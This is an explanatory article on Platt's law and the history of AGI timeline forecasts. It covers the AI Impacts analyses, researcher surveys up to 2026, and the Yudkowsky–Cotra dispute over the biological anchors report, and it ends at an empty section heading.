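The correction does not show that experts know better than anyone else. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. The AGI researchers may have known something that their colleagues didn't, but AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* offers another explanation, that people who already expect rapid progress are more likely to go into the field. Either way, forecasters with different backgrounds gave noticeably different dates, which we would not expect if they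 were all choosing the same reasonable-sounding number.

### AI Impacts' version of the data

In 2015 AI Impacts published its edited version of the collection, a set of 65 predictions that people were still arguing about in 2021. The editors removed duplicates, survey results that had been entered as single predictions, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and entries that did not seem to be about general AI. They also added a few predictions that Wang and Potter had missed.

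Some of the deleted entries show how the way answers are recorded can give a collection a typical predicted time until AI that nobody chose. One group of people had apparently been asked whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. According to AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, the original data recorded everyone who answered "within 70 years" as predicting 70 years and ignored the rest.

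Using Armstrong's rules, AI Impacts got a median predicted date of 2030 both before and after these changes. Its own rule, which never halves a deadline, gave a median date of 2037 and a median forecast distance of 30 years, the same as in Platt's law.

If the change of rule moved the distances as much as it moved the dates, Armstrong's rules would give a median distance of about 23 years, closer to Bostrom's 20. The choice between Bostrom's number and Platt's may therefore depend mostly on how the analyst treats loosely worded deadlines. The 30-year figure is probably a little high, since AI Impacts regards its dates as upper bounds.

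The same data can also help test whether the distance has stayed constant. AI Impacts found a correlation of 0.13 between the year of a prediction and its distance, so the year accounts for less than 2% of the variation in distance. If all the forecasters had named the same date, as Ben did in the invented example, the correlation would have been −1.

AI Impacts also compared predictions made before 2000 with later ones. For any given number of years, the share of forecasters who expected AI within that many years of their prediction differed between the two groups by no more than about 15 percentage points. The median predicted date moved from 2024 in the earlier group to 2042 in the later one. If the typical predictions in the two groups were made about twenty years apart, that is a drift rate of 0.9.

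These results seem to support the typical-distance reading, but the data could have hidden a large change. AI Impacts compared about 18 people before 2000 with 41 afterward. With groups that small, a gap would have to be about 38 points to reach the usual 5% significance level in a standard statistical test (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test). A 15-point gap is thus compatible with either no change or a fairly big one.

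None of the forecasters before 2000 were AGI researchers, but 13 of the 41 later ones were. AGI researchers tended to expect AI sooner than other AI researchers did, so including them could have shortened the later distances and hidden an increase among everyone else.

Above all, most of the predictions date from the decade or two before the analysis, so the low correlation reveals little about long-run trends, according to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*. Even if a forecaster had kept the same predicted date throughout that period, the time remaining would have shrunk by only ten or twenty years, which is hard to detect among forecasts that range from a few years to more than a century.

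The collection contains only six predictions from before 1980, and all of them put AI less than the median of 30 years away. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability of all six doing so would be 1.6%. This suggests that forecasters were more optimistic in the early decades, which is consistent with the median of 22 years for the famous forecasts made before 1971.

However, the result depends heavily on which six predictions are in the collection. Turing's forecast cannot be one of them, since it was 50 years ahead. With it added, six of the seven are below the median, and the probability of at least that many by chance is 1 in 16. Many early pessimists also gave no date. As Armstrong noted in *AI timeline predictions*, people in the early days of computing were very willing to say that AI was impossible, whereas later skeptics were more likely to say that it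 would take a century or two. Part of the apparent lengthening may therefore come from skeptics starting to give dates.

### Can failed forecasts discredit new ones?

Fifteen of the 95 predictions in the 2012 paper had already failed, because their dates had passed without human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala plotted how many years ahead these fifteen had placed human-level AI and saw an "uncanny similarity" to the rest. They concluded that recent forecasts might well share the biases of the failed ones.

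AI Impacts objected that this reasoning ignores a selection bias, because short forecasts fail sooner than long ones. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person guesses that AI is 10 years away, another says 20 and a third says 30. The table shows the date each guess implies and marks those that failed by the end of 2010.

| Year of guess | "10 years" | "20 years" | "30 years" |
|---|---|---|---|
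| 1980 | 1990 (failed) | 2000 (failed) | 2010 (failed) |
| 1990 | 2000 (failed) | 2010 (failed) | 2020 |
| 2000 | 2010 (failed) | 2020 | 2030 |

The six failed guesses are 10, 20, 30, 10, 20 and 10 years, which average 16.7. All nine guesses average 20. People made the same guesses in each decade, so the failed ones are shorter on average only because the long guesses from 1990 and 2000 have not had time to fail.

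So when failed forecasts look the same as all forecasts, people's forecasting habits have probably changed. Suppose the three people in 2000 had all said AGI was 14 years away. None of their guesses would have failed by 2010. The five failures from 1980 and 1990 would average 18 years, and so would all nine guesses. The averages match only because the forecasters of 2000 predicted shorter waits than the earlier ones did. The match that Armstrong and Sotala took as a sign of continuity therefore suggests, if anything, that recent forecasts differ from old ones.

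The size of this distortion depends on how far ahead the forecasts look compared with the time between them. If the three groups had spoken a century apart, every guess by the first two would already have failed, and the failures would fairly represent what those groups had predicted. In the MIRI data, according to AI Impacts, the typical forecast looked about twenty years ahead and the typical gap between forecasts was also about twenty years, so the distortion is serious.

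The objection weakens the inference from failed forecasts, but it doesn't show that forecasts got shorter. Armstrong and Sotala judged the similarity by eye, from only fifteen failures. In the invented example, the selection bias creates a difference of just over three years, which would be easy to miss in a chart of fifteen scattered points. The direct comparison of predictions before and after 2000 avoids this bias because it includes every forecast, failed or not.

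### Public statements run earlier than surveys

Everyone in these collections had a reason to make a public prediction, and someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred. AI Impacts imagines ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and a collector will record their dates. The others will describe a 2050 without AI, and the collector may not notice that they have made a prediction.

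The original data included the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor as a prediction by Kurzweil but not by Kapor, which had a similar effect. Surveys are less prone to this problem because they record both yes and no answers. They are also quick to answer and usually anonymous, so they attract people with no particular message to promote.

To estimate how much this matters, AI Impacts matched seven surveys with public statements by similar kinds of people. Three of the surveys had medians within the range of the matching statements. Of the other four, three were later than the statements, by 7, 11 and 23 years, and one was two years earlier. On average, these four were just under ten years later. AI Impacts put the overall gap at about a decade in one place and at less than a decade in another.

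This estimate is rough because the 23-year difference comes from a group with very few statements to compare, and one set of interviews counted as both a survey and a set of statements. The true gap could also be larger, because a public statement may give only a latest date.

A gap of ten years, even if approximate, is a problem for any law about what people in general believe. If public statements center on thirty years, the same kinds of people might give answers that center on nearly forty when asked.

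### Which readings of the law the collections fit

These data contradict the literal claim that people always predict AGI thirty years ahead. In Armstrong's coding, only about one prediction in twelve was for 26 to 30 years ahead, while one in eight was for more than 75 years ahead.

The evidence fits the typical-distance reading better. From roughly the 1990s onward, the typical public prediction put AI between the low twenties and thirty years away, with no clear trend. The evidence for earlier decades is thin and points to shorter distances. AI Impacts' version has six predictions from before 1980 and about a dozen from the next twenty years, too few to show that predictions have always put AI thirty years away.

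The collections provide little evidence that bias explains the pattern of forecasts. Armstrong argued in *AI timeline predictions* that well-informed modern experts would be extremely unlikely to produce the same distribution of forecasts as their biased predecessors. But his comparison relied on the failed forecasts, and the separate argument comparing experts with non-experts used the wrong column of a spreadsheet. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* found weak evidence of a tendency to predict AI in about twenty years, and little evidence that bias caused it.

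The best remaining argument for bias is that predictions from before and after 2000 look so similar. The world changed a good deal in that time, so attentive forecasters might have been expected to change how many years away they placed AGI. AI Impacts counts this similarity as some evidence against the forecasts' accuracy, but adds that a reasonable person who had already waited for years could also expect the same number of years to remain.

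## Surveys of AI researchers from 1972 to 2026

Surveys reach people who would never volunteer a prediction, because surveyors ask everyone on a list, such as everyone who published at a certain conference, for a date. Surveyors can also measure the drift rate directly by asking similar people the same question some years later. Nobody did this on a large scale until 2016, so earlier surveys provide some evidence about forecast distance but very little about drift.

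### Surveys before 2016

In 1972 Donald Michie asked 63 computer scientists how long human-level AI would take. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. But Michie's survey had no options between 20 and 50 years, so nobody could choose the 30 years that Platt's law predicts.

A respondent who expected AI in thirty years might have chosen 20 as the nearest option. If everyone rounded this way, the median answer of 50 means that at least half of them expected to wait more than 35 years. But if they read each option as a deadline, someone expecting thirty years would have chosen 50, and the median respondent could have expected any wait between 20 and 50 years. Either way, Michie's respondents were probably less optimistic than the famous forecasters of their time, whose median forecast was 22 years.

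The next surveys usually cited date from 2005 to 2011, and most were small. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counts 19 surveys on the subject since 1972 and reports that most of the combined forecasts fell between 2035 and 2050, which was 24 to 45 years away for surveys from 2005 to 2011. It also says that every combined forecast was later than 2030, which conflicts with Michie's median of 2022. Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013 gave a median of around 2040 to 2050, or 27 to 38 years away.

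These surveys fit Platt's law best. However, some respondents were attending conferences on general AI, and people who work on general AI tend to expect it sooner than other AI researchers do. Their answers may therefore be a poor guide to what the profession as a whole expects.

### Surveys since 2016

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 352 replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported their combined forecast, a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061, 45 years after the survey. Grace's group, AI Impacts, has since repeated the survey three times with nearly identical questions, which makes it the best available test of Platt's law.

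The 2022 survey had 738 respondents. For the 2023 survey, the group invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, and 2,778 people answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes that survey. The fourth survey took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives the fourth survey's median date as 2042.

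Zhang and colleagues ran a separate survey in 2019. They invited everyone who had published at the 2018 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML and analyzed the forecasts of 296 people. They defined human-level machine intelligence as machines doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting events. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, it asked them about a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The news outlet Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers from October 1 to 9, 2026, about a system that can do a wide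 range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person.

| Fieldwork | Surveyor | Respondents | What was to happen | Median date | Distance in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Michie | 63 | Human-level AI | 2022 | 50 |
| 2005–2011 | Various | Mostly small groups | Varied | Mostly 2035 to 2050 | 24 to 45 |
| 2012–2013 | Müller and Bostrom | 170 | Machines do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 to 2050 | 27 to 38 |
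| 2016 | AI Impacts | 352 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | 296 | Machines beat the median worker at over 90% of tasks | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | AI Impacts | 738 | As in 2016 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | AI Impacts | 2,778 | As in 2016 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | AI Impacts | 1,580 | As in 2016 | 2042 | 18 |
| 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute | At least 264 | AI outperforms top professionals at non-physical work | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 | 24 and 21 |
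| 2026 | Cybernews | 103 | AI matches a well-trained person at many intellectual tasks | 2029 to 2031 | 3 to 5 |

None of the four AI Impacts surveys had a median forecast between 25 and 35 years away. The median was 45 years away in 2016 and 37 in 2022, then fell to 24 and then 18 in the next two surveys, so it passed thirty in the fourteen months between the second survey and the third. The median of the four figures is 30.5 years, and someone who saw only that number might conclude that researchers have always said about thirty.

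The Forecasting Research Institute's dates look too early for Platt's law, but the date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave that an 80% chance, so an overall median has to allow for the other 20%.

The experts' conditional forecast gives a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of 40% and 60%, so the overall chance reaches 50% in 2057 or 2058, some 31 years after the survey. This figure is rough because it combines the median answers to two separate questions and assumes that the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. It is still the closest match to Platt's number in any recent survey. However, the panel answered only one round of questions, so we can't tell whether its forecast date is moving later.

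Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a Cybernews poll in which 22.3% of respondents thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years, which puts the median answer at three to five years. The sample was small, and the definition of AGI was much easier to meet than the Forecasting Research Institute's, so the poll is weak evidence that researchers in general have shortened their forecasts this much. It does show that a substantial number of them no longer think AGI is far off, at least on an undemanding definition.

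### How fast the date has moved

Platt's law requires a drift rate of about 1, but the AI Impacts surveys gave an earlier date every time.

| Interval | Time between surveys | Change required by Platt's law | Actual change | Drift rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to August 2022 | About 6 years | 6 years later | 2 years earlier | −0.3 |
| August 2022 to October 2023 | 14 months | 1 year later | 12 years earlier | −10 |
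| October 2023 to December 2024 | 14 months | 1 year later | 5 years earlier | −4 |
| 2016 to December 2024 | About 8.5 years | 8.5 years later | 19 years earlier | −2.2 |

Between 2016 and 2022 the researchers' forecast date barely moved, so the wait got shorter, as it did for Ben in the invented example. The exact drift rate is uncertain because it depends on the method of combining forecasts. Zhang and colleagues reanalyzed the 2016 answers with their own method and got 2058 instead of 2061, a bigger difference than the change between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. But no reasonable method would produce the six-year postponement that Platt's law requires, unless it affected the two surveys very differently.

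The change between 2022 and 2023 is far too large for that explanation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports it as 13 years instead of 12, because the 2022 date falls close to the boundary between 2059 and 2060. The obvious explanation is the sudden progress of language models, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two surveys.

The median date may also have moved earlier because AI Impacts invited authors from four more venues in 2023. If researchers who publish in those venues expect AI sooner, including them would have moved the date even if nobody had changed their mind. This cannot be the whole explanation, because AI Impacts used the same six venues in 2024 and the date moved another five years earlier.

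The 2016 and 2022 surveys mostly show how the profession's answers changed, since a new group of researchers replied each time. Zhang and colleagues instead wrote to all 352 people who had answered in 2016 and matched 49 of them with their earlier answers. For these 49, the combined date moved from 2062 to 2076 in a little over three years, a drift rate of about 4. AGI was therefore eleven years further away in their new forecast than in their old one.

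That result is the best support for habitual postponement in any of these surveys, but it isn't strong. The change was not statistically significant in a sample of only 49 people, and the 2019 survey's new respondents gave a date only two years later than the 2016 respondents had. The new respondents' drift rate was about 0.6, somewhat less than Platt's law requires. They also answered a question that used a different definition.

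Researchers surveyed in 2019 did not expect human-level AI any sooner than those surveyed in 2016, but forecasts for more specific achievements had changed. The median estimate for when an AI would write a *New York Times* bestseller was 2034, 25 years earlier than the 2016 survey's median of 2059. Zhang and colleagues suggest that new language models were responsible for this change.

Researchers may have had a good reason to become more optimistic about AI writing novels without changing their date for human-level AI. They could have expected robots or reliable long-term planning to take the longest. But the same pattern would appear if people gave a date for human-level AI without thinking about the steps toward it. By 2023 the date for human-level AI had moved as well, which makes it harder to argue that researchers would put it the same number of years away whatever happened.

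### How much depends on the question

In the 2023 survey, the predicted dates for machines that beat people at every task and machines that can do every occupation were 69 years apart. There was also a gap in the 2022 and 2024 surveys, although it has been shrinking.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
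| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

AI Impacts assigns questions to respondents at random, so the gap cannot come from more cautious people answering the question about occupations. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the 2024 survey do not know why the gap is so large, but they think the different definitions and ways of asking may contribute.

Platt's law fails on the occupation question too. The forecast dates were 142, 93 and 74 years away, all far more than thirty. The date moved 66 years earlier in a little over two years, a drift rate of about −28. The exact rate is not very meaningful, because dates in the next century can move by decades when people change their probabilities only slightly.

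The raw answers from 2016 suggest that people think only roughly about such distant events. Asked how long full automation of labor would take, the median respondent gave 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. These round numbers, each double the last, fit Yudkowsky's suspicion that people settle on a figure that sounds reasonable, although the figure here was 100 years rather than thirty. Rounding does not make a forecast worthless, since nobody could justify 97 years over 100.

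The form of the question also affects the answers. Surveyors ask about half the respondents how likely human-level AI is by certain dates, such as 10, 20 and 40 years away. They ask the rest how many years it will take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Both groups are describing the same beliefs, yet Zhang and colleagues found that people who named years gave waits 57% shorter than people who named probabilities. If the wait were 50 years in the group naming probabilities, it would be about 21 in the group naming years.

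A surveyor could therefore get a forecast distance well above or well below thirty years by choosing one form of the question. AI Impacts and Zhang and colleagues combine the answers to both forms, so their published medians fall between two quite different sets of beliefs. This makes the forecast distance in any one survey less certain than the sample size suggests. The drift rate is more reliable, because AI Impacts used both forms every time and their effects should largely cancel out in comparisons between its surveys.

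Respondents can also be insensitive to how the target is defined. The 2019 target was easier than the 2016 one, since machines had to beat the median worker at over 90% of economically relevant tasks instead of beating all workers at every task. An easier target should get an earlier date, but Zhang and colleagues got 2060 for the easier one and 2058 for the harder one. The comparison is imperfect because different people answered the two surveys three years apart, but it suggests that many of them were answering a general question about human-level AI and paying little attention to the details.

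The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be years after somebody builds it. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks colleagues will argue about it until 2045 should answer 2045. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticizes the use of questions about what other panelists will say. A discussion of that criticism notes that researchers sometimes ask about other people's views to encourage honest answers. Even so, the institute's dates are not directly comparable with those from AI Impacts. The eight-year difference between 2042 and 2050 may come entirely from the question and the choice of people, rather than from experts moving their forecasts later between 2024 and 2026.

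### Who answers the surveys

Most researchers invited to take these surveys don't reply. About 20% replied to Zhang and colleagues in 2019, 15% replied to AI Impacts in 2023 and 10% replied in 2024. One reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) doubted the value of a survey with a 15% response rate, because researchers who were unconcerned about AI's dangers might not have opened it. Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive could be skewed in the same way if people who think it is far away find the subject less interesting.

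AI Impacts has tried to prevent selection bias in its survey. According to its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, it writes to each researcher individually, sends reminders and pays people to take part. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people left after discovering what the survey was about. AI Impacts also cites an analysis of 199 surveys, which suggests that a response rate of about 10% is normal for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

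A survey with a normal response rate can still be biased, but the biases that researchers have measured mostly make the predicted dates too late. People who earned their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely as the average researcher to answer the 2023 survey, and they expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. Zhang and colleagues found a similar difference in 2019: researchers who had studied in Asia predicted waits 49% shorter than those who had studied in North America.

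Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too. Portfolio reports that these companies have been publishing less in the venues from which AI Impacts draws its invitations. Their staff may well expect faster progress. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) drew on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found that academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than company researchers. The interviews were about what might happen once AI automates AI research, so they only suggest which way the missing answers would move the median.

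Optimists about AI tend to go into the field, which biases surveys of researchers toward earlier AGI dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists this among the limits of expert surveys, and better recruitment of respondents cannot fix it.

These biases matter more for the forecast distance than for the drift rate. If the people who answer always expect AI ten years sooner than their colleagues, every survey's forecast will be ten years too early, but the drift rate will be correct. For Platt's law to hold, the bias must have grown enough to hide a large postponement. A drift rate of 1 from 2016 would have put the 2024 median at about 2069, 27 years later than the median AI Impacts found. The known change in who answers probably pushed forecasts later instead, since the companies' researchers became harder to reach during those years.

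The predicted dates may still be inaccurate. Grace and colleagues warn that the AI researchers they surveyed, though experts in AI, are not necessarily good at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters have a record of accurate predictions, though usually about events much closer than AGI. Their median date was only three years earlier than the experts'.

Both groups may be underestimating the current pace of progress. The research organization METR measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that AI systems can complete with 80% reliability. The record was 1.5 hours when the institute's survey opened in April 2026. The median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added a model that had reached 3.1 hours.

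## The biological anchors report and the dispute of 2020 to 2022

In 2021, Yudkowsky brought up Platt's law while attacking a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy. Her 169-page draft report from 2020 used a long calculation to estimate when "transformative AI" might arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The blogger Scott Alexander's review *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives her forecast as a 10% chance by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and an almost 80% chance by 2100. Yudkowsky gives her median as 2050, so the median was 30 or 32 years away when she wrote the report. Both dates were earlier than those in the latest large surveys of AI researchers at the time Yudkowsky wrote, which put human-level AI more than forty years away.

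### How Cotra arrived at the date

Cotra tried to estimate when somebody could afford to train a neural network that does as much computation as a human brain. A neural network is a program with many adjustable values, called parameters, and training means adjusting them until the program performs well.

Cotra started from an estimate by her colleague Joe Carlsmith that the brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. The middle figure, 10¹⁵, is based on about 10¹⁵ connections between brain cells, each passing on one signal a second, with one operation per signal. Cotra assumed that engineers would be ten times less efficient than evolution, which raised the figure to 10¹⁶. A supercomputer in Japan was already faster than that, so by Moravec's reasoning strong AI should have been possible. Cotra argued that it did not yet exist because training a network takes vastly more computation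 than running it. She estimated the computation needed for training in six ways and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

| What the estimate is based on | Operations needed for training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human childhood | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Neural network, feedback within minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Neural network, feedback within hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Neural network, feedback within years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
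| The size of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| All of evolution since the first nervous systems | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The childhood figure multiplies the brain's 10¹⁵ operations per second by the billion or so seconds it takes to grow up. It is hardly more than the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had required, which is a good reason to give it little weight. The evolution figure multiplies 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁰ animals and 10⁵ operations per second for each animal, as if every animal were a tiny worm. The three neural-network figures differ because a system that must wait years to find out whether it did well needs far more training than one that finds out in minutes. (The weights in Alexander's list add up to 90%, and he doesn't account for the rest.)

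In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations, so 10³³ would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected three trends to close the gap. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. Better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to about 1% of a large country's GDP. Transformative AI would become affordable once its training cost fell within that budget. Cotra used six estimates, each with a wide range, so her dates were also widely spread, with a midpoint around 2050.

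### Yudkowsky's argument from the law

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, before the characters who speak for Open Philanthropy tell Yudkowsky their report's forecast, he asks whether it puts AGI about thirty years away. They answer that the median is 2050, and he explains Platt's law. At this point, he has shown only that one forecast matches a rule of thumb, which is weak evidence of bias.

He then suggests how bias could have produced the match. When the characters mention their allowance for better algorithms, he replies that he had been wondering what "tunable underdetermined parameters" had let them hit thirty years so exactly. A calculation with several poorly known inputs can give many dates. An author who already finds 2050 sensible may keep adjusting an input that gives 2035 until the result looks right, without intending to cheat.

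Alexander made up an example of how easily this can happen. A Victorian scientist in 1858 notices that the Moon travels through space and concludes that ships will do so once they are as big as the Moon. The largest ship is about 200 meters long, and he takes the Moon to be 350,000 meters across, about a tenth of its real diameter. Ships have been doubling in length every 15 years, but he raises this to 18 because the newest one is unusually large. Ships need about 10.8 more doublings, so he predicts spaceships in 2052, the same year as Cotra's median. His reason for the adjustment is plausible, but without it he would have predicted 2020, 32 years earlier.

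Yudkowsky's last complaint is that the estimate had not changed since the 1980s. He was indignant that thirty years still sounded reasonable in 2020, "while the air is filling up with AI smoke". He implies that forecasters who paid attention to progress should by then have been giving much shorter estimates.

The surveys of the time support only part of this. Researchers' median date for human-level AI barely moved between 2016 and 2022, despite rapid progress in language models. But in 2020 that date was still about forty years away, so Cotra would have had to choose a date near 2060, rather than one thirty years away, to match what most researchers found reasonable.

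Yudkowsky also uses a foolish character called Humbali to suggest why somebody might settle on thirty years. Humbali thinks a median thirty years away is about as uncertain as anyone can be. A later median would mean claiming that AGI probably won't arrive within thirty years, and an earlier one that it probably will, and both claims sound overconfident to him. He has also moved his estimate toward the opinions of people he respects, which lay on both sides of his own.

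Humbali's reasoning would justify any number equally well. Somebody whose median is 15 or 60 years away could make the same two claims about that number, so the argument only makes people comfortable with the figure they started from. It plausibly describes how a figure survives in a group of friends who all adjust toward one another, but it is not evidence about Cotra, and Yudkowsky says that Open Philanthropy does not argue like Humbali.

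### How far the inputs could move the date

A simplified version of Cotra's calculation shows roughly how much room she had for adjustment. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who commented below *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, wrote that Cotra saw a 50% chance that 10³⁵ operations would be enough with the algorithms of 2020. A million dollars bought about 10²³ operations that year, which left a gap of about 12 orders of magnitude.

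A quantity that halves or doubles every T years changes by about 0.30/T factors of ten a year. If algorithms halve the computation needed every 2.5 years, they close 0.12 factors of ten a year. Cheaper hardware closes another 0.12 and rising budgets 0.15, for a combined 0.28 after rounding up slightly. The total is 0.40 a year, so the gap of 12 factors of ten closes in 12 / 0.40 = 30 years, in 2050. This calculation omits the faster rise in spending that Cotra expected before 2025 and the ceiling she put on it later, which shift the date in opposite directions.

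The table shows what happens to the date if only the rate of algorithmic progress changes.

| Algorithms halve the computation needed every | Years to close the gap | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 32 | 2052 |
| 2.5 years | 30 | 2050 |
| 2 years | 28 | 2048 |
| 16 months | 24 | 2044 |
| 1 year | 21 | 2041 |

Varying the halving time within Cotra's own range of two to three years moves the date by only about four years. Alexander, paraphrasing the Open Philanthropy side of the dialogue, writes that the model isn't very sensitive to this input, which is true within that range. A more extreme value, halving every year, would bring the date forward by nine years. Still, the input that Yudkowsky joked about could not have produced the match with Platt's law by itself.

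The amount of computation needed makes a bigger difference. At 0.40 factors of ten a year, each additional factor of ten in the requirement delays the date by 2.5 years. If the requirement were 10³⁰ operations instead of 10³⁵, the date would be about 2037. At 10⁴¹ it would be 2065, or later once spending reached its ceiling. Cotra's weights, which are her personal judgments, determine where the median falls between those dates. Someone who gave the childhood estimate more weight could get a much earlier median without disputing any measurement.

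Alexander was uneasy that four of the six estimates gave dates within twenty years of 2050, although the six ranged over 17 factors of ten. The simplified calculation explains most of this. The forty years from 2030 to 2070 are enough to close a gap of 16 factors of ten, so any requirement between 10²⁷ and 10⁴³ operations gives a date in that period. Five of Cotra's six estimates are in that range, though the ceiling on spending could easily delay one of them past 2070. Rapid exponential growth turns very large disagreements about computation into fairly small disagreements about dates, even if no one tampers with the inputs.

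Cotra departed from measured trends in two places. A study of image-recognition programs by the OpenAI researchers Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had found that the computation needed fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate, which made her date later, because she thought a new and harder task would allow slower progress. The price of computation had recently been halving only every three to four years, but she expected new chips to restore a faster trend, which made her date earlier. Using the measured rates for both would bring the simplified date forward by about five years, to the middle of the 2040s, so these two choices together did little to move her estimate toward thirty years.

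Alexander tried a larger change, lowering the spending ceiling to 0.1% of GDP, slowing economic growth, speeding up algorithmic progress, slowing hardware progress and rearranging the weights. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that his changes "don't really do much". But some of them worked against each other, so the small total is a poor guide to the effect of any one change. The thirteen-year shift also matters a good deal for Platt's law, because it moves the forecast from 32 years away, which fits the law, to 45 years away, which does not.

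Cotra could therefore have reached dates at least ten years either side of 2050 with assumptions that many readers would have accepted. Yudkowsky's suspicion is therefore possible, but nobody in the dispute produced evidence that she adjusted anything to reach a date she had in mind. A commenter called davidad came closest to saying that she had, and he approved. He described the weights as if somebody had tuned them to give a median that sounded as plausible as Platt's law, which would make the report acceptable to people who expected AGI after 2100 and would otherwise have dismissed it.

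### Would the method have given 2050 in earlier years?

Yudkowsky has his opponents reply that their range of dates is very wide, that they reached it by several routes, and that other people's mistakes don't prove that they have made one. Their best reply is that a sound method might give 2050 no matter what year it is used. They say they tried to show this in the report by applying the same method as of earlier years.

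If so, the method's drift rate is near 0, while Platt's law requires a rate near 1. But the claim comes from characters Yudkowsky wrote, and he gives no figures for the earlier years.

The simplified calculation shows why the claim is likely to be true but proves less than it seems to. If the gap was 12 factors of ten in 2020 and had been closing by 0.40 a year, it was 24 factors in 1990. At that rate it would take sixty years to close, which again gives 2050. Any model that assumes steady trends will return the same date whichever year it starts from, even if its author picked the inputs in 2020 to get 2050. A successful backcast would show that the method does not postpone its date as time passes, but it could not rule out the suspicion that the author chose a date thirty years away at the outset.

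A fairer test would use only what people knew in the earlier year. Someone in 2010 who faced a gap of 16 factors and didn't foresee the rise in spending would have expected progress of 0.24 factors a year, and so a date of about 2077. Someone in 1988 would probably have left out training, because most AI programs then did not have a long separate training phase. Yudkowsky makes this point when his opponents call Moravec's omission obvious. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, agreed in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that neither he nor Cotra would have made a similar estimate in 1990, because they would have had too little information for it to make much sense.

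Moravec's forecast in *Mind Children* is the closest thing to an actual use of the method in an earlier year. If his date was 2010, the forecast moved forty years later between 1988 and 2020, a drift rate of 1.25, which is close to the rate Platt's law predicts. This supports Yudkowsky's complaint that each new forecaster corrects the last one's mistake and arrives at a later date.

But Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped Cotra with the report, disputed that reading of Moravec. He pointed to a sentence where Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to have enough computing power for a humanlike machine before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to have it by 2030. Christiano took the forecast to be somewhere between those dates, with a wide margin. Kokotajlo found a passage in the book where Moravec wrote that machines would surpass people in every important way within fifty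 years, by 2038. If Moravec's forecast is dated to 2030, the drift rate falls to about 0.6, and if it is dated to 2038, the rate falls below 0.4. The case that biological forecasts are steadily postponed therefore depends on using the earliest date anyone has found in Moravec's book.

Yudkowsky predicted that two years before the end of the world, somebody would publish another biologically inspired estimate putting AGI thirty years away. This prediction could settle the matter if Cotra or someone else repeated her calculation every few years with new information. A median that kept moving later by a year each year would count strongly in his favor, and one that stayed near 2050 or moved earlier would count against him.

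### The argument over the data

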